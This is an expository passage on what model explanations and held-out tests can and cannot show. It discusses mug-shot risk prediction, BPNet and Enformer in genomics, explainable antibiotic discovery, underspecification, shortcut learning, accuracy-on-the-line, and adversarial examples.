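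To avoid projecting their own ideas onto the pairs, the researchers asked 54 paid participants to interpret them. Each participant looked at 50 pairs, guessed which face had the higher predicted risk and learned after each guess whether they were right. Participants were right 51.4% of the time with real mug shots, barely better than chance, but reached 67% with the artificial pairs after 30 examples. Nearly 40% of participants described the difference as one of grooming. The researchers then made new pairs that held grooming roughly constant, and about 22% of the comments on these referred to how heavy or full the face was.

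Other participants then rated real mug shots for both features, to check that they matter outside the artificial pairs. In 9,604 cases held out from training, defendants whose faces were rated one standard deviation better groomed had a detention rate 2.0 percentage points lower, and those whose faces were rated one standard deviation fuller had a rate 2.8 points lower. Adjusting for demographics and other facial traits hardly changed the association for fullness, but it halved the one for grooming and left it only marginally significant. The two features were also largely new to people who know the courts. Fifteen staff members of a public defender's office and a legal aid society mentioned them only a few times when asked what in a defendant's appearance matters to judges.

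The evidence so far is observational, and judges know things that a photograph doesn't show. A well-groomed defendant may behave more confidently in court or explain the case better to a lawyer. Grooming may also reflect poverty, mental illness or drug use. Ludwig and Mullainathan adjusted for these three, but mostly by having participants guess them from the mug shots, and such guesses are a weak substitute for medical or financial records.

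They then ran an experiment with 1,000 online participants, 500 for each feature. Acting as judges, participants saw pairs of invented defendants, each with a criminal charge, a prior record and an artificial face, and chose which one to detain. The researchers randomly chose one face in each pair to make better groomed (or fuller) and made the other less so. Participants never met the defendants, so the defendants' confidence and eloquence could not affect the choice.

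Participants were more likely to detain the less groomed or less full-faced defendant in a pair. The effects were small, 1.3 percentage points for grooming (p = 0.055) and 1.9 for fullness (p < 0.01), although the faces in a pair differed by an average of 3.7 standard deviations in grooming or 4.4 in fullness. If the associations among real defendants were linear, differences that large would correspond to gaps in detention rates of about 7 and 12 percentage points. The comparison is rough, since choosing between two defendants is a different task from deciding a single case, and Ludwig and Mullainathan warn against reading much into the size of the effects. But the experiment gives little reason to think the whole association is causal.

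The experiment also can't show that appearance by itself affects real judges, because the participants were not judges and altering a face's grooming unavoidably altered other aspects of it. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that only a field experiment could settle this. Their suggestions include varying the size or angle of the screen on which a judge sees the defendant and changing defendants' grooming before the hearing. Facial fullness would be harder to vary in a courtroom. A computer could alter the video feed, but they suspect this would be a legal grey area.

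### Editing the DNA that a network reads

Experiments come closer to answering the original question when researchers can directly change a model's real-world input. This is possible in regulatory genomics, the study of how DNA controls gene activity. Proteins called transcription factors bind to short DNA sequences called motifs and help switch genes on or off. Biologists know many motifs but know less about how their arrangement affects binding.

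In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network called BPNet on measurements from mouse embryonic stem cells. Given 1,000 bases of DNA, BPNet predicts how strongly each of four transcription factors binds at every position. On chromosomes held back from training, the predicted positions of binding peaks matched the measured positions about as well as two repetitions of the experiment matched each other.

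To find out what BPNet had learned, the researchers used feature attribution to score every base by its contribution to the predicted binding. They grouped the high-scoring stretches into motifs and then ran simulated experiments on the network. They inserted the motif for a protein A into random DNA and recorded the height of its predicted binding peak, h_A. They then added the motif for a protein B at a distance d and recorded the new height, h_AB. If the ratio h_AB / h_A is above 1, the model predicts that the second motif strengthens A's binding.

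The simulations produced two main hypotheses about a transcription factor called Nanog. One was that a nearby motif for another factor, Sox2, strengthens Nanog's binding, but a nearby Nanog motif does not affect Sox2's binding. The other was that the effect of a nearby motif on Nanog's binding rises and falls with distance, peaking about every 10.5 bases. The DNA helix makes one turn in roughly that distance, so Nanog may bind best when the two motifs are on the same side of the helix.

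Avsec and colleagues tested the first hypothesis with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. In a region of the genome with both motifs, they changed two bases in either the Sox2 or the Nanog motif. For each edit they grew three independent cell lines and compared them with unedited cells. The results all matched BPNet's predictions. Breaking the Sox2 motif abolished Sox2 binding there and also weakened Nanog binding, including at the intact Nanog motif nearby. Breaking the Nanog motif weakened Nanog binding in the surrounding region but had no noticeable effect on Sox2 binding.

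This is good evidence for a causal claim. The edits were tiny, the control cells were unedited, and the predicted asymmetry could easily have failed to appear. However, all the edits were in a single region. Using three cell lines for each edit guards against an accident in one of them, but it doesn't show that other regions behave the same way.

The edits also left the distance between the motifs unchanged, so the hypothesis about the helix remained untested. A direct test would compare the effects of inserting five bases between the two motifs with those of inserting ten or eleven. Five would turn one motif almost to the opposite side of the helix from the other, while ten or eleven would bring it nearly back to its original side. Avsec and colleagues instead show that Nanog motifs in the mouse genome tend to occur at the favoured distances from one another, and that Nanog binds more strongly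 at these distances. The second finding comes from the same binding data used to train BPNet.

The spacing between motifs in the genome can also mislead. Among the most common distances between pairs of motifs, 83% traced back to the remains of ancient viruses that had copied themselves into many places. Motifs in these copies are a fixed distance apart because the copies descend from the same original sequence, whether or not the distance affects binding. Common ancestry is therefore a confounder. Avsec and colleagues excluded such sequences when they looked for motifs that occur together more often than expected by chance.

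DeepSTARR, a later neural network, predicts the activity of enhancers (stretches of DNA that increase the activity of genes) in fruit-fly cells. Its developers extracted the rule that two identical copies of a motif can have different effects, depending on the bases next to them and their distance to other motifs. To test such rules, they measured more than 40,000 natural and mutated enhancers from flies and humans. The results supported the rules and showed that they can extend to human enhancers. With that many mutations, the choice of one favourable region can't explain the success, as it could in BPNet's single test.

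Other checks use more measurements but no intervention. *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* applies a similar method to weak motifs and to how accessible the DNA is to proteins. It checks the motifs by comparing what two networks learned from the same 154,827 regions, one trained on accessibility and the other on the binding of five transcription factors. Agreement makes a motif less likely to be an artefact of one measuring technique. But both networks were trained on the same natural sequences, so both could learn a misleading association from them, such as one due to common ancestry.

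Researchers can also use a model to design new DNA and then test the design. *AI learns to write code that activates genes in mammals*, from the IMP, a research institute in Vienna, describes a test of fifteen artificial enhancers in mouse embryos. All fifteen activated a gene in the intended tissue, though with so few tests the true success rate could be as low as about 82% (the one-sided 95% limit). The result shows that the method can produce working sequences, but people can make such sequences without understanding why they work. To test a stated rule, the researchers would also have to build enhancers that break the rule but are otherwise as similar as possible.

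### A failure with differences between people

A model can be reliable for one question about a DNA sequence and much less reliable for another. BPNet predicted the position of binding well, but its predictions of the total amount of binding in a region had a rank correlation of only 0.62 with the measurements, compared with 0.94 between repeated experiments. Avsec and colleagues expected something like this, because the total also depends on conditions that a short stretch of DNA doesn't determine.

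The most discouraging example comes from models that predict how active a gene is from the DNA around it. Enformer, which DeepMind and the biotechnology company Calico introduced in 2021, takes a sequence of almost 200,000 bases as input. It predicts well which genes are more active than others, even in stretches of the genome that were not in its training data. An obvious use is to change one base in the input to see what a genetic variant does. If the predicted activity rises, researchers infer that the variant increases the gene's activity.

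In 2023, Huang and colleagues and Sasse and colleagues tested this inference on people in separate *Nature Genetics* papers. They gave Enformer and similar models the DNA of hundreds of individuals and compared the predictions with the measured activity of each person's genes. The models explained little of the variation between individuals. For many genes, people with higher predicted activity tended to have lower measured activity.

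An invented example shows how this can happen to a model with an excellent score. Suppose gene A has an activity of 100 in one person and 104 in another, and gene B has activities of 10 and 9 in the same two people. A model predicts 98 and 97 for gene A, and 11 and 12 for gene B. The correlation between the four predictions and the four measurements is 0.999, because the model correctly predicts that A is much more active than B. Yet for both genes, it predicts the wrong direction for the difference between the two people.

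Enformer and similar models learned from a reference genome, which is a single standard sequence. Their training data included differences among thousands of genes, but not differences in the same gene between people. The models therefore learned associations across genes, which users treated as the effects of changing a single DNA letter. But a sequence feature that is common near active genes does not necessarily make a gene more active when it is added.

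The 2023 tests relied on natural genetic variation rather than edited DNA, so they were not strictly experiments. Neighbouring variants are often inherited together, which makes it hard to tell which one is responsible for a difference. This does not explain the models' errors, however, because the models received all the nearby variants and still often predicted the wrong direction for their combined effect.

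Newer models have reduced this problem but not removed it. Further training such networks on the DNA and gene activity of many individuals has improved predictions for the genes included in the training, but much less for other genes, so the networks seem to have learned facts about particular genes more than general rules. AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, predicts the direction of a single variant's effect better than earlier models. At its release, however, its developers called personal genome prediction a known challenge and said they had not designed or validated the model for it.

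The DNA case also shows why a few successful edits are limited evidence. BPNet correctly predicted the results of editing one carefully chosen region, but a model could do that and still be wrong about the direction of many other changes. A laboratory that wants to rely on a model's explanations therefore needs to test a broad sample, including cases it did not choose for their clarity.

### Antibiotics with and without an explanation

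The search for new antibiotics allows a rough comparison between models with and without explanations. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* describes how Stokes and colleagues trained a neural network on 2,335 compounds that laboratories had tested against the bacterium *E. coli*. The network identified halicin, which proved to be a broad-spectrum antibiotic with an unusual structure, although nobody had extracted an explanation for the selection from the network.

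Wong and colleagues added an explanation step in work published in late 2023. They tested 39,312 compounds against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of serious infections, and trained neural networks on the results. The networks then scored about 12 million more compounds. For promising ones, a search algorithm removed parts of the molecule to find a smaller piece that still scored highly. The researchers called this piece a rationale and used shared rationales to group compounds into possible new classes of antibiotic.

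They tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, and active compounds were more common in the classes based on rationales. One class worked against two kinds of antibiotic-resistant bacteria, methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* and vancomycin-resistant enterococci. It also reduced infection in mice.

*Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a review, calls this a significant advance over "black-box" methods such as the one that found halicin. It says the halicin work lacked a mechanistic explanation, citing halicin's low structural similarity to known antibiotics, about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. But low similarity shows only that the compound is unusual. Stokes and colleagues investigated how halicin kills bacteria and found in laboratory experiments that it disrupts the flow of protons across their membranes. They would not have learned this from a rationale, which identifies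 the part of a molecule responsible for a high score. That may help chemists, but it doesn't describe what the molecule does to a bacterium.

The mouse experiments had a similar limit. They showed that compounds from the class fight infection, which is what matters to patients, but the compounds might work for reasons unrelated to the rationale. To test the rationale, chemists could alter only the highlighted piece of a molecule and, separately, alter only another piece of similar size. If the rationale is right about the chemistry, the first change should reduce antibacterial activity much more than the second. They could also attach the highlighted piece to an inactive molecule, but a failure would be harder to interpret because the piece might need particular neighbours to work.

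*Pre-trained molecular representations enable antimicrobial discovery* describes a model that predicts which compounds stop bacteria from growing. Laboratory experiments confirmed its predictions that three drugs developed for human targets inhibit *S. aureus*. These experiments don't test any explanation of the model, because the results would have been the same if the researchers had explained it incorrectly or not at all.

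### Isolating what the explanation added

When researchers test the candidates to which a model gives its highest scores, successes count in favour of the scores. To learn whether an explanation adds anything, they need to compare candidates that have the same score but differ in whether the explanation supports them:

P(success | score, supported by explanation) versus P(success | score, not supported)

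Wong and colleagues found that active compounds were more common in the classes based on rationales. This is encouraging, but attributing it to the rationales would require comparing compounds with equal model scores. In a hypothetical example, 40 of 100 compounds with a rationale are active, compared with 20 of 100 without one. If the model had given the two groups average predicted probabilities of activity of 40% and 20%, its scores would already account for the whole difference. If both groups had an average score of 30%, the rationale would have added information.

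An explanation could be valuable even if it failed this test. It might help scientists think of candidates that the model had never scored, or recognise a bad hypothesis before testing it. To measure this value, a study would have to give three groups of scientists the same budget for experiments and count how many of each group's hypotheses survived. One group would get only the model's scores, a second the scores and the explanations, and a third the scores and sham explanations, for example from a model trained on shuffled labels. The third group is needed because any suggestive picture may prompt a good idea from an expert. No published study seems to have made this full comparison.

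In Ludwig and Mullainathan's work, participants learned to recognise higher-risk faces from artificial pairs but not from real mug shots. This is good evidence that people can learn something about the network from the artificial pairs. It doesn't measure how many of the resulting hypotheses are true, and two hypotheses are too few to estimate that. The pairs also revealed only part of what the network had learned. Grooming and fullness, combined with all the facial and demographic features the researchers already knew about, explained only 27% of the variation in the network's predictions.

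Avsec and colleagues compared their motifs with those found by two standard programs, MEME and HOMER, which look for sequences that occur unusually often. They used data from an earlier experiment in which other researchers had removed Oct4 or Sox2 from cells and recorded which stretches of DNA became more or less accessible. BPNet's locations for the relevant motifs matched the affected stretches better than either program's did. This is a fair comparison with existing methods, and the data come from a real intervention. But the locations depend on both the network and the method of interpreting it, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

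Avsec and colleagues also tried to predict how much removing Sox2 would change accessibility at each location, once from the network's internal representation of the sequence and once from the list of motifs they had extracted. The internal representation gave better predictions, so the network is the better choice for someone who only wants to forecast the effect of removing Sox2. The researchers used the extracted rules to choose which two bases to edit and to predict which of the two proteins would be affected.

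## Why can a model pass its test and fail on shifted data?

Enformer did well on held-out stretches of the reference genome but badly at predicting differences between people. Models in many fields have failed in a similar way, for one of two reasons. Sometimes the most accurate model for the training distribution has to use a feature that will not be predictive elsewhere. In other cases, many models are equally accurate on the training distribution but only some would work elsewhere, and which one training produces is more or less arbitrary.

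### When the most accurate model is the wrong one

Suppose a model can classify images by shape or by colour. Shape gives the right label for 85% of images in any setting. Colour gives the right label for 98% of the training images, but only 2% of images in another setting. Suppose also that their errors are independent. Then shape is wrong and colour is right on 14.7% of training images (0.15 × 0.98), while shape is right and colour is wrong on 1.7% (0.85 × 0.02). So when the features disagree in training, colour is right about nine times out of ten, and an algorithm that minimises training errors has to follow colour.

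*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case of this kind. In the training distribution, colour agreed with the label 98% of the time. A model trained in the usual way was nearly 99% accurate on that distribution, but only 14% accurate once the relation was reversed. A predictor restricted to shape scored about 85% on both. A developer who chose between them by held-out accuracy would pick the first model, which fails under the reversal, and a larger held-out test set would only make the developer more confident in that choice.

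D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this a structural failure in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink is informative, possibly reflecting things the doctor knew that the photograph doesn't show, so the most accurate model for those photographs would use it. But the network is supposed to help with the diagnosis, before anybody has marked the skin. Similarly, a model that ignored the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data would predict the recorded deaths less accurately.

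### When the data cannot decide

Now suppose that shape and colour are both right on every training image. Code the label and both features as +1 or −1, and let the model output the sign of

s = (1 − w) · shape + w · colour

where the weight w is between 0 and 1. On the training images both features equal the label, so s equals the label too, whatever w is. Every model of this form scores 100%, on the training images and on the held-out ones. On images where colour is reversed, s = (1 − 2w) · label, so the model gets everything right if w is below ½ and everything wrong if w is above ½. A model that weights the features differently from image to image can score anything in between. Lipton's orange basketballs are a case of this kind.

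D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors with similar expected error on the training distribution but different behaviour elsewhere. If F is the set of all predictors the procedure can represent, R(f) is the expected error and ε is a small tolerance, the set of equally good predictors is roughly

F* = { f in F : R(f) ≤ lowest achievable R + ε }

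F* may well contain a predictor that would transfer. But a procedure that looks only at R(f) can't tell that predictor from the others.

A model need not be a neural network to pass its test and fail on shifted data. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. Both β = 0.8 with D = 2 and β = 0.35 with D = 20 give a growth rate of 0.3 a day, and both would fit the first weeks equally well. But the standard equations imply that about 8% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 58% in the second. The forecast the developer gets depends on where the fitting procedure happened to start.

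### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on data like the training data but fails on data where the intended rule would still work. In the paper's account, only some of all possible rules fit the training examples, and some of those memorise the examples and fail on the held-out test set. The rules that pass the test include both shortcuts and the intended rule, and only out-of-distribution data can separate them.

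One demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A person would classify the pictures by shape, but one could also use location or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A simple three-layer network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to chance when the objects appeared in other places, because it had learned to classify them by location.

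Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two sources. One is the data, which may contain an easy alternative to the intended rule, as when nearly all photographs of cows show grass. The other is the learning method, which selects features that separate the categories, even if those features don't fully describe any category. For example, standard image networks classify a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant, because texture is usually enough to tell objects apart in the standard datasets.

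In the stars and moons example, the network's design led it to rely on location, even though the pictures did not favour location over shape. The choice of shortcut was therefore not entirely arbitrary. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have taken this shortcut. So training can lead to the same shortcut every time, even when the data do not determine which rule the model learns.

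### Changing only the random seed

A neural network's initial weights are random, and so, usually, is the order of its training examples. A number called the random seed fixes both. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model on the same data several times with different seeds and checked that the resulting models had nearly equal scores on the held-out test set. They then ran stress tests, which are evaluations of behaviour that the held-out test set doesn't check. If a structural conflict fully explained the failures, all the models should fail in the same way. Different failures would mean that the data and training procedure don't fully determine how a model behaves on the stress tests.

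They use three kinds of stress test:

- A stratified test compares performance across subgroups of the ordinary test data, such as patients with different skin types.
- A shifted test measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as blurred images.
- A contrastive test changes one thing in a single input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't, or fails to change when it should.

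For the shifted tests, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger model that had first learned from another 300 million images. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and surroundings.

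| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the held-out test set, and a copy's held-out accuracy did not predict its accuracy on pixelated images. On ObjectNet, accuracy varied about twice as much as on ordinary photographs for the ResNet-50 copies, and about five times as much for the BiT copies. All the copies had the large drops in accuracy shown in the table, so changing the seed explains only a small part of the failure.

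The medical results are similar but rest on fewer models. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the seed of the last stage of training. On images from a type of camera absent from the training data, their AUCs varied more than on the ordinary test set (p = 0.007). Two of the networks were almost equally well calibrated on each of the four familiar camera types, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one. Ten networks for identifying skin conditions gave weaker evidence when their results were split by skin type. Their accuracy varied more than chance would suggest for one type (p = 0.03), but the researchers examined four types and call the analysis exploratory.

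For the contrastive test, D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, from scratch five times and adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. They had the 100 models judge whether "a doctor is walking" is closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The models all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the original similarity task. But the correlation between a model's answers about professions and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and it was only weakly related to the task score. An accurate model therefore didn't need the gender stereotype, and some models relied on it much more than others.

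Transparent models have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Neighbouring variants are so closely correlated that one can replace another, so each model used a different selection. All the models did about equally well on British participants, but their performance on this group was only weakly correlated with their performance on other participants (rank correlation 0.135). Anyone could read the models' weights, but choosing among the models would require knowing which variants are causal.

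Varying the seed explores only a small part of F*, which is why D'Amour and colleagues call their protocol conservative. Agreement between seeds is weak evidence that a model is sound, as the stars and moons example shows.

Another approach is to impose the desired behaviour and check whether accuracy falls. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, predicted ten-year survival for 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. Two standard methods, trained on the same data, produced different curves relating cancer stage to survival. Both curves contradicted the doctors' expectation that, all else being equal, survival never improves at a later stage. The researchers asked clinicians which features should have such a one-way relation and built the answers into training. The constrained models predicted as well as the others, so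 the unwanted curves on this dataset were due to underspecification. If the constraint had reduced held-out accuracy, a structural conflict would have been a likely explanation, though the doctors might also have been wrong.

### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented a medical case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then tested them on held-out images from the same places and on images from elsewhere. The network trained on both had the highest AUC, 0.931 on held-out images from NIH and Mount Sinai, but its AUC on the Indiana images was 0.815.

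The pooled data contained a large shortcut, since an image's source strongly predicted whether it showed pneumonia. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. Roughly nine in ten of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and four in five of those without it came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the lungs show, gives an AUC of 0.861. Networks could use this shortcut because they could tell the two sources apart in more than 99.9% of cases. Geirhos and colleagues mention a hospital-specific metal token on the scans.

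Zech and colleagues then varied the training data. When they selected images so that pneumonia was equally common at both sources, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one source as at the other, the score on the pooled test set rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. This is good evidence of a structural failure, because the failure followed when the researchers created the conflict. The hospital is a confounder because it affects both how an image looks and how likely the patient is to have pneumonia.

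Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers often took images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another, so any visible difference between the sources predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, called this a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts. They reported that recent systems looked accurate but failed in new hospitals. Using explanation methods, they traced the predictions to features unrelated to the disease. They also warn that success at another hospital is not enough to show that a model avoids shortcuts, since that hospital's data may contain the same ones. For instance, if two hospitals both X-ray their sickest patients in bed, a model that recognises beds will pass at both.

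Such shortcuts depend on how people assemble the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each built to detect one particular shortcut. If such a network can tell infected from uninfected patients better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. In COVIDx, a public collection made by computer scientists, the networks could predict the label from differences in sharpness and contrast. They could not do so in three collections curated by medical professionals, but those collections may still contain shortcuts that the networks were not built to detect.

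Performance can also drop when the hospital stays the same. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on a second set of patients from the same institution, collected over a longer period that ran to the start of 2022. The AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The virus and the patients changed during that time, so a shortcut is only one possible reason for the drop.

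### Evidence that test accuracy does transfer

If failures like these were typical, held-out accuracy would be a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that it is often an excellent one. They trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and measured each one's accuracy on a held-out test set and on shifted data. After a standard rescaling of both accuracies, the models lay close to a straight line:

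Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For example, if a = 0.7 and b = 0, models with held-out accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% would score about 82%, 88% and 95% on the shifted data. Each model loses accuracy, but their ranking stays the same.

Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, were tested on a newer collection made in nearly the same way. Their held-out accuracy on CIFAR-10 accounted for 99.7% of the variation in their rescaled accuracy on the new images. The figure was 98.4% for satellite images from later years. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, it was 88% among models first trained on ImageNet, but 54% among models trained from scratch. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved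 it along the line relating the two accuracies rather than above it.

This is consistent with the experiments with random seeds, because D'Amour and colleagues compared models with the same held-out accuracy, whereas Miller and colleagues compared models whose accuracies differed widely. In the ImageNet table, the more accurate BiT had twice ResNet-50's accuracy on ObjectNet, while changing the seed changed that accuracy by less than a percentage point in most cases. The held-out score is therefore a good guide for choosing between ResNet-50 and BiT.

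Miller and colleagues also derive the line mathematically for a simple case. The data form two clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, and the shift moves the centres of the clouds in a random direction. With so many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the direction any given classifier uses, so the shift affects all classifiers in much the same way. Reversing the relation between colour and label is different because it shifts the data along a direction that some models use and others don't. The proof therefore explains the line for shifts unrelated to the models' shortcuts, but it does not establish how common such shifts are.

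### Where the line breaks or reverses

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. The clearest was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to test whether models can detect breast cancer. Its shifted data come from a hospital with different staining and imaging. Models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals they were trained on scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on the new one.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) examined the same dataset more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They retrained only the last layer of each of ten networks, for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions that did better on the familiar hospitals did slightly worse on the new one. The trend became obvious when they produced a wider range of models by training 24 copies of the last layer at once, with a penalty for relying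 on the same features. They also found such reversals, to some extent, in four of five other datasets.

According to Teney and colleagues, earlier studies missed this reversal because of the models they chose. When Teney and colleagues kept only models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the reversal disappeared and they saw only a vertical band of models with equal held-out accuracy. Researchers commonly discard every model with less than the best held-out accuracy, which makes a trade-off impossible to observe. Teney and colleagues say they can't estimate how often reversals occur. They also note that the best published methods for Camelyon17 use built-in knowledge about the task to beat all of their models at both the familiar and the new hospitals. So the trade-off holds among models of a given kind, and better methods may avoid it.

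Another objection is that the benchmarks may not reveal whether a model relies on a shortcut. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shift will reveal this reliance. They show that when the conditions hold, models' accuracy on the original data no longer has a strong positive correlation with their accuracy on the shifted data. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still show that correlation, so they judge these benchmarks unsuitable for testing reliance on shortcuts. They recommend looking for data from real events that broke an association, such as a pandemic.

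This is a good reason not to cite the line as proof that models have no shortcuts, but the line can still matter to somebody deploying a model. If most real changes resemble the newer photographs or the later satellite images, held-out accuracy will usually rank models correctly, even if they contain shortcuts. We can't estimate how often real changes reverse an association from benchmarks that were selected because they do.

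Averages can also hide a reversal within a single benchmark. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, and tested them on 71,433 images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. Across models, held-out accuracy correlated with accuracy on these images at 0.86. The researchers then searched for the subset of images with the lowest correlation, and found one of 55,000 images (77% of the total) where it was −0.60.

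The relation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on new images can reverse on three quarters of the images and still be strongly positive overall. Suppose model B has a higher held-out accuracy than model A. On 77% of the new images, A scores 70% and B 68%. On the remaining 23%, A scores 50% and B 90%. Overall, A scores about 65% and B about 73%, even though most patients would be slightly better off with A.

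The researchers searched for images that produce a reversal with one group of models and measured the correlation with another, because such a search might otherwise find a reversal in any dataset. Picking the images that models most often get wrong did not produce one. The size of the subset ranged from about half of a set of online comments to 6% of a set of drawings. In the X-ray data, the models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura (the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged central chest cavity, which are groups a doctor would recognise. However, a correlation of −0.60 doesn't measure the size of the loss, which could be a couple of percentage points, as in the invented example.

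### What scale and broader data change

More examples from the same distribution don't help if colour and label agree in all of them, because every new example fits both the colour rule and the shape rule. Examples from elsewhere can help, depending on how reliably shape predicts the label. If shape is always right, a few images in which colour and label disagree are enough in principle to rule out the colour rule. If shape is right only 85% of the time, a few such images change little, because predicting from colour still produces fewer errors overall. The developer would then have to change the proportions in the data or the training objective.

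The results for large image models fit this. BiT, which was trained on 300 million additional images, was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test in the table, so broad training data greatly reduced the damage. BiT's accuracy still depended on the seed, less than ResNet-50's for pixelated images but more for altered contrast. Teney and colleagues cite a study that attributed the robustness of CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on captioned images from the internet, to the variety of its training data rather than its quantity. Miller and colleagues found that models pretrained on other data and used without further training lost less accuracy under a shift than the usual line predicts. Adapting such models to a specific task often put them back on the line.

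Large datasets still contain many potential shortcuts. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) looked for misleading attributes, such as snow-covered ground in pictures of polar bears, in 11 image datasets. Between 43% and 74% of the images in each dataset had at least one, with 62% in ImageNet. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticised the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees that a model will be accurate in deployment.

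Models that combine text and images can take a shortcut by ignoring one of the two. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studies reward models, which score the answers of other AI systems. These models were supposed to judge answers to questions about images, but they learned patterns in the text alone that worked well on held-out data from the same source and badly on data from other sources. Changing the training method to target these patterns raised average accuracy on six shifted tests from 68.1% to 78.5%.

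*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests whether models can learn to avoid shortcuts in general. The researchers further trained two models that answer questions about images, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion, on images in which a familiar association misleads. They kept some types of association entirely for testing. The more types a model was trained on, the better it did on the unseen types, so it had learned something more general than a list of exceptions. But its accuracy on ordinary images fell. This may be because the familiar association is usually right on ordinary images, so a model that relies on it less loses useful evidence. The researchers suspect that the models may instead have picked up new shortcuts from the additional training. Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, and a larger one might better distinguish when an association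 applies.

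## What do adversarial examples show about what a model has learned?

The failures described so far occurred on images from new hospitals, cameras or collections, but a model can also fail on an image that looks identical to one it gets right. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made image classifiers give wrong answers by changing images in ways people would hardly notice. They called the altered images adversarial examples and were able to make one from every image they tried, for every network they studied. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a varied set of altered photographs "ostrich", although the average change was about 0.65% of the brightness range.

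Lipton discusses this finding under transferability and notes that it is not overfitting in the classical sense. An overfitted model does well on its training data and badly on held-out data, whereas these networks did well on both. They had never been given images altered this way. Lipton adds that a human would not make such mistakes, a claim researchers have since tested on people.

### Why a held-out test set misses them

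In one of Szegedy and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, a small network misclassified 2.0% of the test images. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate only to 2.2%. Adversarial changes of about the same size raised it to 100%.

A held-out test set estimates the expected error, but adversarial examples concern the worst-case error:

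E[ max ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here δ is a change to the input, and the maximum is over all changes that count as small enough. The expected error can be close to 0 while the worst-case error is close to 1, because an average over naturally occurring images gives almost no weight to the altered ones.

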